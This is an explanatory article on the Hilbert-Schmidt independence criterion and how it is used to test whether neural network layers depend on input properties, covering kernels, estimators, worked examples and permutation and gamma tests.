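# Testing whether neural representations depend on input variables with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

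## What does it mean for a representation to depend on an input variable?

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures statistical dependence between two variables, which may be numbers, long vectors, categories or pieces of text. Together with a significance test, it lets researchers judge whether a sample of paired observations gives evidence that the variables are related. Since about 2018, some researchers have applied it to neural networks by pairing a network's activations with some property of its input. A finding of dependence means that the activations contain at least some information about that property.

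Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations. The vector of activations that an input produces at a layer is the input's representation at that layer. It often has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and hardly any of them has an obvious meaning. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what networks compute, want to know which properties of the input this vector depends on.

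An input variable is any quantity attached to an input. It can be a region of an image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), for example, treats the perturbation of each image patch as a variable and measures the dependence between that variable and the model's output. It can also be a labelled property, such as the species of a bird or the sentiment of a sentence, or a function computed from the whole input, which no single pixel or neuron holds. *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, by Reimers, Runge and Denzler, studies one such function, the symmetry of a skin lesion's outline, which dermatologists use in diagnosis. Changing a lesion's symmetry in a photograph also changes its area, mean colour or border length, so a researcher cannot edit the symmetry alone to see how the network's output changes. A test of statistical dependence doesn't require such an edit,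 because it needs only the value of the property for each image.

We can also ask whether a layer of an image classifier depends on the vertical position of the object in the picture. Reimers and colleagues studied a similar question on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. They tested the classifier's output instead of a layer, held the true label fixed, and used a different test from HSIC. They defined position as the object's centre of mass, and they hoped for a classifier whose scores would not vary with it. For one classifier, they found that the score depended on vertical position for 51 of the 80 classes and on horizontal position for 10. They had expected a gap between the two directions for this classifier because its training included random left-right flips. For another classifier, the counts were 54 and 16. To test a layer, the data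 for each picture would be a vector of, say, 512 activations and one number, the height of the object's centre as a fraction of the picture's height.

### Independence over a distribution of inputs

Write X for an image drawn at random from some collection, Z = f(X) for its representation at the chosen layer, and V for the vertical position of the object. Z and V are independent when their joint distribution equals the product of their marginal distributions:

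P(Z, V) = P(Z) · P(V)

The joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of activations and position, while each marginal describes one variable alone. The equation holds when pictures with the object near the top produce the same distribution of activations as pictures with the object near the bottom. Knowing V then doesn't improve a guess about Z. Any departure from the equation counts as dependence, however slight and whatever its shape. In *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* (2007), Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues posed the problem in this form, asking whether a sample of pairs comes from a joint distribution that factorises.

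A trained network without built-in noise gives the same vector for the same picture every time, so all the randomness in Z comes from the draw of the picture. The layer therefore trivially depends on the picture as a whole, unless its output is constant. Asking about dependence is informative only for a specific variable and a specific distribution of inputs, and changing the dataset can reverse the answer even if the weights stay the same.

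Suppose a layer's activations Z reflect only the colour of a thin border around each image. In ordinary photographs, kites and birds tend to be high up and surrounded by blue sky, while cups tend to be lower down and surrounded by kitchens, so Z and the object's height V are dependent. If we paste the same objects at random heights, clear of the border, onto randomly chosen backgrounds, the dependence disappears. In a third collection, where every object is exactly centred, V is constant, and no layer of any network can depend on it because a constant is independent of everything.

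Real datasets contain many such pairings. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of cars and highways, which appear together in many photographs. A highway in the background does not make something a car, and a classifier that relies on the highway can fail badly on pictures taken elsewhere. Z and V may likewise be dependent because of a confounder, a third variable that influences both. Causal definitions are stricter. *ICON decomposition* (2026) scores a variable by how much a layer's activations vary when an intervention sets that variable to different values. A variable with no causal path into the image scores zero, whatever it correlates with.

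Statistical dependence also doesn't change when a variable is re-expressed by an invertible function. If Z depends on height in pixels, it also depends on the logarithm of that height. Reimers and colleagues point out that their method cannot distinguish two features that are invertible functions of each other, and that it will also select any feature that contains a relevant one. For example, a layer that depends on vertical position also depends on the pair of vertical and horizontal position. Saying that a layer depends on vertical position is therefore a weaker claim than saying that it computes vertical position.

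### Correlation, densities and kernels

Correlation, the obvious first test, can miss dependence because it measures only the linear relation between two variables (Fukumizu, 2007, *Kernel Methods for Dependence and Causality*). It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Suppose a unit in the layer has activation (V − ½)², where V is uniform between 0 and 1. Its activation is zero for objects at mid-height and grows towards the top and bottom of the picture. V determines the activation completely, yet their correlation is exactly zero, because the falling half of the curve cancels the rising half. Networks are built from non-linear functions, so there is little reason to think such cases are rare.

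Gretton and colleagues constructed harder examples of variables that are uncorrelated but dependent. They drew two independent variables from a range of mostly non-Gaussian distributions and mixed them by a rotation, which made them dependent but left them uncorrelated. They then added noise dimensions to each variable and rotated the resulting vectors. Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations cannot detect this dependence. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, cannot locate it either, because the dependent directions have the same variances and covariances as the noise.

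Another approach is to estimate P(Z, V), P(Z) and P(V) from the data and compare them. If Z and V are single numbers, we can divide the plane into cells and count the points in each. This doesn't work for a representation with 512 coordinates, because cutting each coordinate into just two halves gives 2^512 cells, about 10^154, and any dataset leaves practically all of them empty. In experiments by Gretton and colleagues, a test based on counting points in cells never detected the dependence when each variable had only four dimensions, even with 2,048 samples.

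Mutual information, the standard measure of dependence in information theory, usually requires the same density estimates. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2018) said they preferred HSIC for this reason in *"Dependency Bottleneck" in Auto-encoding Architectures*. Earlier researchers had used estimates of mutual information to argue that networks "compress" their input late in training, but Saxe and colleagues had replied that in networks with sigmoid units the effect came from binning the activations and from saturated units.

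Kernels avoid both difficulties, and we can see how by starting from correlation. Two variables are independent if and only if every bounded continuous function of one is uncorrelated with every bounded continuous function of the other, which *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning* (2021) gives as the basic idea behind HSIC. Considering functions of the variables helps with the unit above, whose activation is uncorrelated with V but perfectly correlated with (V − ½)², though nobody can test all such functions one by one.

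A kernel is a function that scores how similar two observations are, and that score equals an inner product between features of the two observations, in a feature space that may have infinitely many dimensions. This is how a kernel method can cover a vast family of functions without listing them. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / σ²)

The similarity equals 1 when the two vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. Computing it requires only the distance between the vectors, whatever their dimension, and no density estimate. For n pictures, a researcher can fill two n-by-n tables, one with the similarities between representations and the other with the similarities between object positions. HSIC measures how closely the two tables agree after centring. For the unit with activation (V − ½)², pictures with nearly equal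 heights always have nearly equal activations, which produces agreement between the tables even though the correlation is zero.

The observations need not be vectors. Gretton and colleagues used kernels on text to test for dependence between passages of the Canadian parliamentary record and their French translations. However, kernels do not remove the problem of dimension. According to *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024), a test with a Gaussian kernel may need very large amounts of data to detect dependence if σ is far from the scale on which the data vary.

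### A measure and a test

Suppose that HSIC between the layer and the object's position, computed on 500 pictures, is 0.004. This value alone doesn't show whether the two are dependent, because chance resemblances in a finite sample push the usual estimate above zero even when the variables are independent. HSIC is a measure of dependence, and a test of independence is a rule for deciding from its value whether the variables are dependent, with a known limit on one kind of error.

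The rule starts from a null hypothesis, the statement that a test tries to reject. Here it is that Z and V are independent. The researcher computes HSIC on the sample and rejects the null hypothesis if the value exceeds a threshold. Two errors are possible:

- The test rejects although Z and V are independent. The level of the test, often 0.05, is the highest rate of such false rejections that it allows, and the researcher fixes it in advance.
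- The test does not reject although Z and V are dependent. Power is the probability that the test avoids this error for a given dependence. Nobody can simply fix it in advance, because it varies with the sample size and with the strength and shape of a dependence that nobody knows yet.

The p-value is the smallest significance level at which the test would reject independence on the observed sample. A p-value of 0.03 means that if the layer were independent of object position, roughly 3 in 100 samples would give an HSIC value at least as large as the one observed. The p-value is not the probability that the layer is independent of position. It also does not measure the strength of the dependence, because a weak dependence can produce a tiny p-value when the sample is very large.

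A rejection is evidence that Z and V are dependent, and the test's level limits how often it rejects when they are independent. A failure to reject may mean that Z and V are independent, or only that the test had too little power to detect their dependence. With a suitable kernel, the HSIC test is consistent, meaning that its power against any fixed dependence approaches 1 as the sample grows, but this does not guarantee high power with 500 pictures.

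### From the criterion to network layers

*Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) introduced HSIC as a measure of dependence. Two years later, Gretton and colleagues introduced the test, observing that kernel measures of independence were already widely used but that no method existed to determine whether the dependence they detected was statistically significant. *Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* (2021) lists applications of HSIC in feature selection, clustering and active learning, and a later use as a training objective for classifiers. Most of the early applications did not involve the internals of neural networks.

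Wu and colleagues made an early use of HSIC on network layers in 2018. They trained autoencoders, which compress an input into a shorter vector and construct an image from it, on 12,500 video frames. During training they tracked a normalised HSIC between the frames and their 512-number representations. HSIC fell when the network had to rebuild the same frame, but they saw no obvious fall before overfitting when the network had to predict a frame 0.2 seconds ahead. A small classifier that had to recognise the action from a single frame reached an accuracy of 0.29 on the predictive representation and 0.14 on the reconstructive one, and they speculated that falling HSIC might mark a less useful representation. They ran no significance test and hardly needed one, because their input variable was the entire frame and only the size of the dependence was in question.

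Researchers began testing for independence in work on language models. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) examines circuits, small subnetworks that supposedly carry out a particular task. If a circuit performs the whole task by itself, the model's task scores with the circuit knocked out should be independent of the full model's scores. Shi and colleagues tested this with HSIC on six circuits. Both artificial circuits passed, as did one of the four that earlier researchers had found in trained models. Passing means only that the test did not reject independence, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often it misses a real dependence.

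By 2026, researchers were also using HSIC in work on removing information from models. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) uses it to check whether a model has forgotten part of its training data. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) bases an unlearning method for language models on the dependence between representations and tokens, the units of text they process. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds a related penalty during training to keep the model's representations of known and unknown concepts from duplicating each other. That penalty uses a linear kernel, so, like ordinary correlation, it can reach zero while a non-linear dependence remains.

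*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) comes closest to the question about the classifier and the object's position. It reports HSIC tests at level 0.05 between a labelled concept and the representations of BERT, an older language model, before and after an attempt to erase the concept. With 20 separate subsamples of 1,000 texts, the test rejected independence in all 20 before erasure and in none after. With 5,000 texts per subsample, it still rejected independence after erasure in 13 of 20 subsamples on one dataset and 10 of 20 on another. The erased representation was the same at both sample sizes, but the larger samples gave the test enough power to detect the dependence that remained.

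## How does HSIC turn dependence into a number?

HSIC computes the covariances between many functions of one variable and many functions of the other, then combines them into one number. Two kernels, one for each variable, determine which functions are used.

### A table of covariances

The feature map φ of a kernel k turns a representation z into its list of features φ(z), so that:

k(z, z′) = ⟨φ(z), φ(z′)⟩

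A second kernel l, with feature map ψ, does the same for the input variable. For example, if ψ(v) is the list (v, v²), then l(v, v′) = vv′ + v²v′². The list can also be infinitely long, as it is for the Gaussian kernel.

The next ingredient is the cross-covariance operator:

C = E[(φ(Z) − μ_Z) ⊗ (ψ(V) − μ_V)]

Here μ_Z and μ_V are the average feature lists, and ⊗ is the outer product, which multiplies every feature in the first list by every feature in the second. When both lists are finite, C is a matrix with one row for each feature of Z and one column for each feature of V, and each entry is the covariance of its row's feature with its column's feature. *Discussion of: Brownian distance covariance* (2010) describes C as a generalisation of this matrix to lists that may be infinite.

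C also determines the covariances of all weighted combinations of features. If f is a function of the representation Z built from the features in φ, and g is a function of the variable V built from those in ψ, then ⟨f, Cg⟩ is the covariance of f(Z) and g(V).

HSIC is the squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm of C. For a matrix, this is the sum of the squares of all its entries:

HSIC(Z, V) = ‖C‖²_HS

Squaring prevents positive and negative covariances from cancelling. In the earlier example, a unit has activation (V − ½)², where V is uniform between 0 and 1. If the activation is the only feature of Z and the features of V are v and v², then C contains the activation's covariances with V and V², which are 0 and 1/180. HSIC is the sum of their squares, 1/32,400, or about 0.00003. HSIC is tiny here, even though V completely determines the activation, because it also depends on the scale of the features.

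*Discussion of: Brownian distance covariance* also considers the largest singular value of C, which is the largest covariance between any pair of unit-norm functions. With characteristic kernels, this value is also zero only when the variables are independent. HSIC is the sum of all the squared singular values, so it includes many weak patterns as well as the strongest one. It is also simpler to compute, because it reduces to averages of kernel values.

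### Averages over pairs of inputs

To see why, draw two pictures independently, with representations Z and Z′ and object positions V and V′. The squared norm of C is the inner product of C with itself, so we can write one copy of C as an average over the first picture and the other as an average over the second. The inner product of two outer products is the product of the separate inner products, which gives:

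HSIC(Z, V) = E[⟨φ(Z) − μ_Z, φ(Z′) − μ_Z⟩ · ⟨ψ(V) − μ_V, ψ(V′) − μ_V⟩]

Only inner products of features remain, and the kernels supply those. Write a(Z) for the average similarity of the representation Z to the representation of a random picture, and b(V) for the average similarity of the position V to that of a random picture. Multiplying out then gives the form that most papers use:

HSIC(Z, V) = E[k(Z, Z′) l(V, V′)] + E[k(Z, Z′)] · E[l(V, V′)] − 2 E[a(Z) b(V)]

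The first term is large if pictures with similar object positions also have similar activations. It would also be fairly large without any dependence if most pictures had similar positions and similar activations, so the other two terms correct for this. Under independence, each of the three expectations equals E[k(Z, Z′)] · E[l(V, V′)]. HSIC is then (1 + 1 − 2) times that product, which is zero.

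The same formula measures a distance between two distributions. A distribution's mean embedding is its average feature list, a single point in feature space. For pairs of a representation and a position, the features are the products in φ(Z) ⊗ ψ(V). The joint distribution P(Z, V) has the embedding E[φ(Z) ⊗ ψ(V)], and the product of the marginals has the embedding μ_Z ⊗ μ_V. Their difference is C. HSIC is therefore the squared distance between the embedding of the joint distribution and the embedding it would have if Z and V were independent. Its three terms follow the pattern of ‖a − b‖² = a·a + b·b − 2a·b. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues, 2013) defines HSIC using this distance, but gives the name to the distance itself rather than its square.

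### When zero means independence

If Z and V are independent, HSIC is zero for any kernels. The converse, that zero HSIC implies independence, holds only if the kernels don't discard information about the distributions. A linear kernel on single numbers has the feature map φ(z) = z, so the mean embedding of a distribution is its mean, and the kernel cannot distinguish two distributions with the same mean. A kernel is characteristic if no two different distributions share a mean embedding.

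For labels, the kernel that equals 1 when two labels match and 0 when they differ is characteristic. Its feature list has one entry per label, so the mean embedding is the list of label probabilities, which describes the distribution completely. For vectors, *Multivariate Differential Association Analysis* (2023) names the Gaussian and Laplacian kernels as characteristic.

Suppose that HSIC is zero and that both kernels are characteristic and bounded. Then every f(Z) is uncorrelated with every g(V), and independence follows in two steps:

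1. Choose one function g, add a constant to make it positive, and weight each picture in proportion to g(V), so that pictures with the object at some heights count for more than others. Since g(V) is uncorrelated with every f(Z), the weighting changes no average of f(Z), and the mean embedding of the representations stays where it was. Because k is characteristic, the entire distribution of representations must also stay the same.
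2. The share of pictures in any region of activation space is therefore the same with and without the weights, which is possible only if the average of g(V) in that region equals its average over all pictures. This holds for every g. The positions in the region thus have the same mean embedding as the positions overall, and because l is characteristic, they have the same distribution.

Z and V are therefore independent.

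Gretton and colleagues proved their 2005 version for universal kernels, whose functions can approximate any continuous function, on compact (closed and bounded) domains. Song, Smola and colleagues (2007) rely on that version in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation* and note that other kernels can still be used but may miss some dependencies. Many networks have activations with no upper limit. The later condition, that the kernel be characteristic, suits them better because the Gaussian kernel meets it even for vectors with arbitrarily large values.

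A simpler kernel is enough when the two variables are jointly Gaussian, because a zero cross-covariance matrix then implies independence, as *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) points out. However, nothing suggests that a layer's activations and an object's height are jointly Gaussian.

### Two estimators

All these formulas contain expectations over the whole distribution of pictures, and a researcher has only n of them. The usual estimator replaces each expectation with an average over the sample:

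HSIC_b = trace(KHLH) / n²

- K is the Gram matrix of the representations, the n by n table whose entry in row i and column j is k(z_i, z_j).
- L is the Gram matrix of the input variable, with entries l(v_i, v_j).
- H is the centring matrix, which has 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. Multiplying K by H on both sides subtracts from each entry the average of its row and the average of its column, and adds back the average of the whole table.
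- The trace multiplies the centred K and the centred L entry by entry and adds up the products.

Centring both tables gives the same result as centring only one, so a program can skip half of that work.

*Sensitivity Maps of the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2016) divides the trace by n², while other papers divide it by (n − 1)². The second version gives a value that is 0.4% larger with 500 pictures and 78% larger with 4.

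In *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples*, Jian, Wang and colleagues (2022) use the second version in a training objective. They want to remove weights from a network that withstands small malicious changes to its input while preserving that robustness. For every layer, their objective penalises HSIC between the representation and the image and rewards HSIC between the representation and the correct label. This is meant to make each layer discard image details that an attacker could exploit and keep the information needed for classification. Like Wu and colleagues, they do not run a test of independence.

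Both versions are biased upwards under independence, because the n² pairs in the sum include each picture paired with itself, and a picture is always perfectly similar to itself in both respects. Song and colleagues derived an estimator without this bias, and they developed their method for selecting features further in *Feature Selection via Dependence Maximization* (2012). Let K̃ and L̃ be the Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and let **1** be a column of n ones:

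HSIC_u = 1/(n(n − 3)) · [ trace(K̃L̃) + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀL̃**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2/(n − 2) · **1**ᵀK̃L̃**1** ]

The three terms in the brackets correspond to the three expectations. **1**ᵀK̃**1** is the sum of all entries of K̃, and **1**ᵀK̃L̃**1** is the sum, over all pictures, of each picture's total similarity in activations times its total similarity in position. The second expectation involves four different pictures, two for each kernel, but the product of the two sums also includes cases where the same picture appears twice. The fractions in front of the terms remove the effect of these repeats. The result equals an average over all sets of four different pictures, so the formula needs at least four pictures.

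The average of HSIC_u over repeated samples equals the true HSIC at any sample size, but a single estimate can be negative even though HSIC itself cannot. Song and colleagues also showed that if the kernel values lie between 0 and 1, the estimate is within 8√(log(2/δ)/n) of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For 500 pictures and a probability of 95%, that margin is 0.69. The bound implies that the estimate converges as n grows, but the margin is far too wide to help anyone interpret an HSIC of 0.004.

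### Four inputs worked by hand

Take four inputs with a binary variable V that has the values 0, 0, 1, 1. It could record whether the object is in the lower or the upper half of the picture. Suppose that the representation is a single activation, also with the values 0, 0, 1, 1. For V we can use the same-or-different kernel from above. For the activation we can use a Gaussian kernel in its other common form, with a 2 in the denominator:

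k(z, z′) = exp(−(z − z′)² / (2σ²))

With a bandwidth σ of 1, two equal activations have similarity 1, and two different ones have similarity exp(−½) ≈ 0.607. The Gram matrices are:

```
        K                             L
1      1      0.607  0.607        1  1  0  0
1      1      0.607  0.607        1  1  0  0
0.607  0.607  1      1            0  0  1  1
0.607  0.607  1      1            0  0  1  1
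```

Every row and column of K averages 0.803, and so does the whole table. Centring therefore subtracts 0.803 from each entry, leaving 0.197 where the activations agree and −0.197 where they differ. Centring also turns the entries of L into 0.5 and −0.5. The signs match in all 16 cells, so multiplying the matching entries of the two tables gives 0.197 × 0.5 ≈ 0.098 in every cell. HSIC is the sum of these products divided by 16, which is about 0.098.

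Without the 2 in the kernel's denominator, the similarity between different activations would be 0.368 and HSIC would be 0.158. A reported bandwidth is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the kernel's formula.

Now suppose the activation has the values 0, 1, 0, 1. Each value of V then occurs once with an activation of 0 and once with an activation of 1. The centred K has the same entries as before, but rearranged. Their signs match those of the centred L in eight cells and differ in the other eight, so the products cancel and HSIC is exactly 0.

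Adding a second unit with activations 0, 1, 1, 0 makes the representation depend on V. Alone, this unit is also independent of V and has an HSIC of 0. Together, the two units determine V, because V is 0 when their activations agree and 1 when they differ. The four representations are now (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the same calculation gives an HSIC of about 0.019. A researcher who checked the layer one unit at a time would miss this dependence.

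Song and colleagues found the same effect in a larger experiment. They generated data with 22 features, of which only the first two determined the class, in a pattern of this "exclusive or" kind. Correlation, mutual information and a version of their own method that started with no features and added them step by step scored features one at a time and failed to find the right two. Their main method started with all the features and repeatedly removed those whose removal reduced HSIC least. It found the right two even in small samples.

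The estimators give quite different values for these four-input examples:

| Representation | trace / n² | trace / (n − 1)² | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.098 | 0.175 | 0.262 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.131 |
| (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) | 0.019 | 0.034 | −0.159 |

The first column gives the exact HSIC if these four inputs are the only ones and are equally likely. The last column treats them as a sample from a larger population. Four inputs provide little information about that population, so the estimate can be negative even for the two units that determine V. If two 0s and two 1s were assigned to the four inputs at random, the single activation would have the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1 a third of the time, and otherwise one of the two patterns with an HSIC of 0, counting patterns as the same if they differ only by swapping the 0s and 1s. The unbiased estimate would average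 exactly 0, and the estimate in the first column would average 0.033.

### Linear kernels

With linear kernels, k(z, z′) = z·z′ and l(v, v′) = vv′, the features are the activations and the height themselves. C is then the ordinary cross-covariance matrix, and HSIC is the sum of its squared entries. For a layer with 512 units and one object height, HSIC is the sum of each unit's squared covariance with height. In the example with activations 0, 0, 1, 1, the covariance is 1/4, so HSIC is 1/16.

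Song and colleagues note that a linear kernel restricts HSIC to second-order dependence, the kind that shows up in covariances. With linear kernels, HSIC is zero for the unit with activation (V − ½)² and for the two units that determine V only in combination.

### A binary variable

Suppose that V is 1 for a share p of the pictures and 0 for the rest. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean embeddings of the representations in the two groups. With the same-or-different kernel on V:

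HSIC(Z, V) = 2p²(1 − p)² · ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖²

The covariance between any feature of Z and the indicator of the group V = 1 is p(1 − p) times the difference between the feature's two group averages. The indicator of the group V = 0 has the same covariance with the opposite sign. Squaring these covariances and adding them over all features and both indicators gives the formula, which has a factor of 2 because the two indicators contribute equally.

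In the four-input example, p is ½ and the factor in front is 1/8. All activations in one group are 0 and all in the other are 1, so the squared distance between the mean embeddings is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 ≈ 0.787. Multiplying this by 1/8 gives an HSIC of 0.098, as before. If the activations are 0, 1, 0, 1 instead, each group contains one 0 and one 1, so the mean embeddings are equal and HSIC is 0.

The distance ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖ is the maximum mean discrepancy, which statisticians use to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. For a yes-or-no property, HSIC therefore measures how differently the representations are distributed with and without the property, but its value also depends on how common the property is. If only 5% of the pictures have it, the factor in front falls from 0.125 to about 0.0045, and the same difference between the groups gives an HSIC 28 times smaller. Song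 and colleagues avoided this with a kernel that weights each binary label by the inverse of its group's size, with opposite signs for the two groups, so that p cancels out.

### Distance covariance

In 2007, Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov introduced distance covariance, a measure of dependence that uses only distances between observations. Its square has the same three terms as HSIC, with ‖Z − Z′‖ in place of k(Z, Z′) and ‖V − V′‖ in place of l(V, V′). A distance is large where a kernel value is small, so the relation between the two measures was not obvious. Early attempts to connect them looked unsuccessfully for a kernel that, like the Gaussian, depends only on the difference between two observations.

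Sejdinovic and colleagues solved the problem with a kernel that also depends on how far each observation is from a fixed point z₀:

k(z, z′) = ½ (‖z − z₀‖ + ‖z′ − z₀‖ − ‖z − z′‖)

For object heights between 0 and 1, with z₀ = 0, this kernel is the smaller of the two heights. Centring removes the first two terms because each involves only one of the two observations, so the choice of z₀ makes no difference and only −½ times the distance remains. When both variables use such a kernel, the two factors of −½ multiply to ¼, so HSIC is a quarter of the squared distance covariance. In the example with activations 0, 0, 1, 1, the squared distance covariance is ¼ and HSIC with the distance kernels is 1/16.

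Linear kernels also gave 1/16, because the linear and distance kernels agree when the only values are 0 and 1. Sejdinovic and colleagues show that raising the distances in the formula to any power q above 0 and up to 2 still gives a valid kernel. Setting q = 1 gives distance covariance, and setting q = 2 with z₀ at the origin gives the linear kernel. For vectors with finite moments, HSIC with q below 2 is zero only under independence, but with q = 2 it can also be zero when the vectors are dependent. Distance kernels have no upper bound, so HSIC with q = 1 exists only if the average distances are finite, whereas the Gaussian kernel needs no such condition.

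## How is the number turned into a test?

No single threshold for HSIC works for all data, because the values that arise by chance depend on the kernels, the sample size and the distributions of both variables.

### The null distribution

The null distribution is the distribution of the estimate HSIC_b over repeated samples when Z and V are independent. In the simplest case, a single unit with linear kernels, HSIC_b is the square of the sample covariance between the activation and the object's height. Under independence, and with many pictures, this covariance is approximately normal with mean zero and variance var(Z) · var(V) / n. So n · HSIC_b is distributed approximately as var(Z) · var(V) · g², where g is a standard normal variable. Because g² has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, it exceeds 3.84 with probability 0.05, and the threshold for HSIC_b is therefore 3.84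 · var(Z) · var(V) / n. Doubling every activation quadruples this threshold, although the dependence stays the same.

Kernels with many features produce a weighted sum of such squares:

n · HSIC_b → Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ ηⱼ gᵢⱼ²

The λᵢ are the variances of the representation's features along uncorrelated directions in feature space, the ηⱼ are the corresponding variances for the input variable, and the gᵢⱼ are independent standard normal variables. Gretton and colleagues derived the weighted chi-squared form, and Zhang, Filippi and colleagues express the weights as the products λᵢηⱼ in *Large-Scale Kernel Methods for Independence Testing*. The sum's quantiles have no simple formula, and its weights depend on distributions the researcher doesn't know.

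Suppose a unit and a property are each 0 for half the pictures and 1 for the rest. With the kernels from the four-input example, the sum has a single weight of 0.197 × 0.5 ≈ 0.098, and the threshold for 500 pictures is 3.84 × 0.098 / 500 ≈ 0.00076. Removing the 2 from the Gaussian kernel's denominator raises the threshold to 0.0012. HSIC grows in the same proportion, so the test result is the same with either version of the kernel on any such dataset, but a threshold calculated for one would be wrong for the other.

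Gretton and colleagues also give the average of HSIC_b under independence. If every observation has similarity 1 to itself, this average is approximately (1 − s)(1 − t) / n, where s is the average similarity between the representations of two random pictures and t is the same for the input variable. For 500 pictures and Gaussian kernels, this average is at most 0.002. The HSIC of 0.004 in the earlier example is therefore at least twice the average under independence, but it could still fall below the threshold if the null distribution is wide.

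### The gamma approximation

Gretton and colleagues approximate the null distribution with a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution on the positive numbers with two parameters, shape and scale. They use the Gram matrices to estimate the mean and variance of HSIC_b under independence, then choose the gamma distribution that matches them. For n · HSIC_b, the shape is the squared mean divided by the variance, and the scale is n times the variance divided by the mean. The researcher rejects independence if n · HSIC_b exceeds the 95% quantile of this distribution.

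In a simulation with 200 observations, the gamma curve closely followed the distribution of 5,000 values generated under independence. In the experiments with rotated variables, the gamma test performed identically to a test with 200 random shuffles and needed about one-hundredth of the computation.

The gamma approximation has no guarantee at any finite sample size, and more data don't necessarily remove its error. A weighted sum of chi-squared variables follows a gamma distribution only if all its non-zero weights are equal. Otherwise the two distributions have the same mean and variance but can differ in the tail, which determines the p-value. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues prefer other methods, including the spectral method. It estimates the weights from the eigenvalues of the two centred Gram matrices, then simulates the null distribution by repeatedly inserting random normal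 numbers into the sum. Its error vanishes as the sample grows, but computing all the eigenvalues takes time proportional to n³.

### The permutation test

A permutation test generates the null distribution from the data. Shuffling the heights among the pictures breaks any link between height and activations but leaves the collection of heights and the collection of activations intact. The procedure is as follows:

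1. Compute the Gram matrices K and L and the observed value T₀ = HSIC_b.
2. Put the heights in a random order, leave the representations where they are, and compute HSIC_b again. Repeat this B times to obtain T₁, …, T_B.
3. Count how many of the shuffled values are at least as large as T₀, and call this number b.
4. Compute p = (b + 1) / (B + 1), and reject independence if p is at most 0.05.

The added 1 in the numerator and the denominator counts the observed arrangement, which is one of the possible arrangements. Many programs report b / B instead. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), this makes most published permutation p-values too small by about 1/B, and it can give a p-value of exactly zero. Using every possible arrangement could never give zero, because the observed one is always included. With 200 shuffles and no shuffled value as large as T₀, the corrected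 p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the corrected formula is exact under certain conditions, which include drawing permutations that differ from each other and from the original order.

The test holds its level because the observations are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This is true of pictures drawn independently from the same collection. If Z and V are also independent, every pairing of the 500 representations with the 500 heights was equally likely, so T₀ is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values. With 199 shuffles, p is at most 0.05 only if T₀ is among the ten largest of the 200 values, and the probability of this is 10/200 = 0.05. Ties can only make a rejection less likely.

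This argument holds for any sample size, number of units or kernel, as long as the researcher chooses the kernel without using the pairing. The median heuristic, which sets the bandwidth to the median distance between observations, meets this condition if the researcher computes it separately for each variable.

The bootstrap resembles the permutation test but draws observations with replacement instead of shuffling them. Pfister, Bühlmann and colleagues (2016), in *Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence*, study both methods for an extension of HSIC to more than two variables. They prove that the permutation test has the correct level, while the bootstrap is guaranteed to reach it only as the sample grows. They also show that the bootstrap's power against any fixed dependence approaches 1 as the sample grows. *Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC* (2020) studies the same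 question for the permutation test. The manual for their software, *Independence Testing via Hilbert Schmidt Independence Criterion* (Pfister and Peters, 2026), describes the permutation test as exact but slow and the gamma test as fast but approximate. By default, the software uses the permutation test with 1,000 shuffles.

### The four inputs again

In the four-input example, V and a single activation both have the values 0, 0, 1, 1. Of the six ways to arrange two 0s and two 1s, two give the observed HSIC of 0.098 and the other four give 0, so the p-value is 1/3. The activation determines V completely, but no test that compares these arrangements can reject independence at level 0.05.

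With six inputs, half of them 0s and half 1s, there are 20 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20 = 0.1. With eight inputs split the same way, there are 70 arrangements, so p can fall to 2/70, or about 0.029, and a rejection becomes possible. These p-values come from listing every arrangement. Using B random shuffles instead approximates them, and p then also cannot fall below 1/(B + 1).

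For the pair of units that determines V only in combination, HSIC is 0.019 in the observed arrangement and one other, and 0.079 in the remaining four. All six values are at least as large as the observed one, so p is 1 even though the observed HSIC is positive.

### Tokens, frames and augmented copies

Data from network studies are often not exchangeable. A researcher may record a representation for every token of a text, every frame of a video, or several augmented copies of one image. Observations from the same source resemble each other, and shuffling them individually breaks up this pattern. The shuffled data then contain far more independent variation than the real data, so the threshold is too low.

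Suppose the four inputs are different images, and the researcher adds an augmented copy of each with the same activation and the same value of V, making eight rows. If the activations match V, shuffling the rows individually gives p = 2/70, so the test rejects independence even though the copies add no information about the relation between Z and V. If the activations are independent of V, and both have two 0s and two 1s across the four images, the activations match V or its reverse a third of the time. The false rejection rate is therefore 1/3 instead of 0.05.

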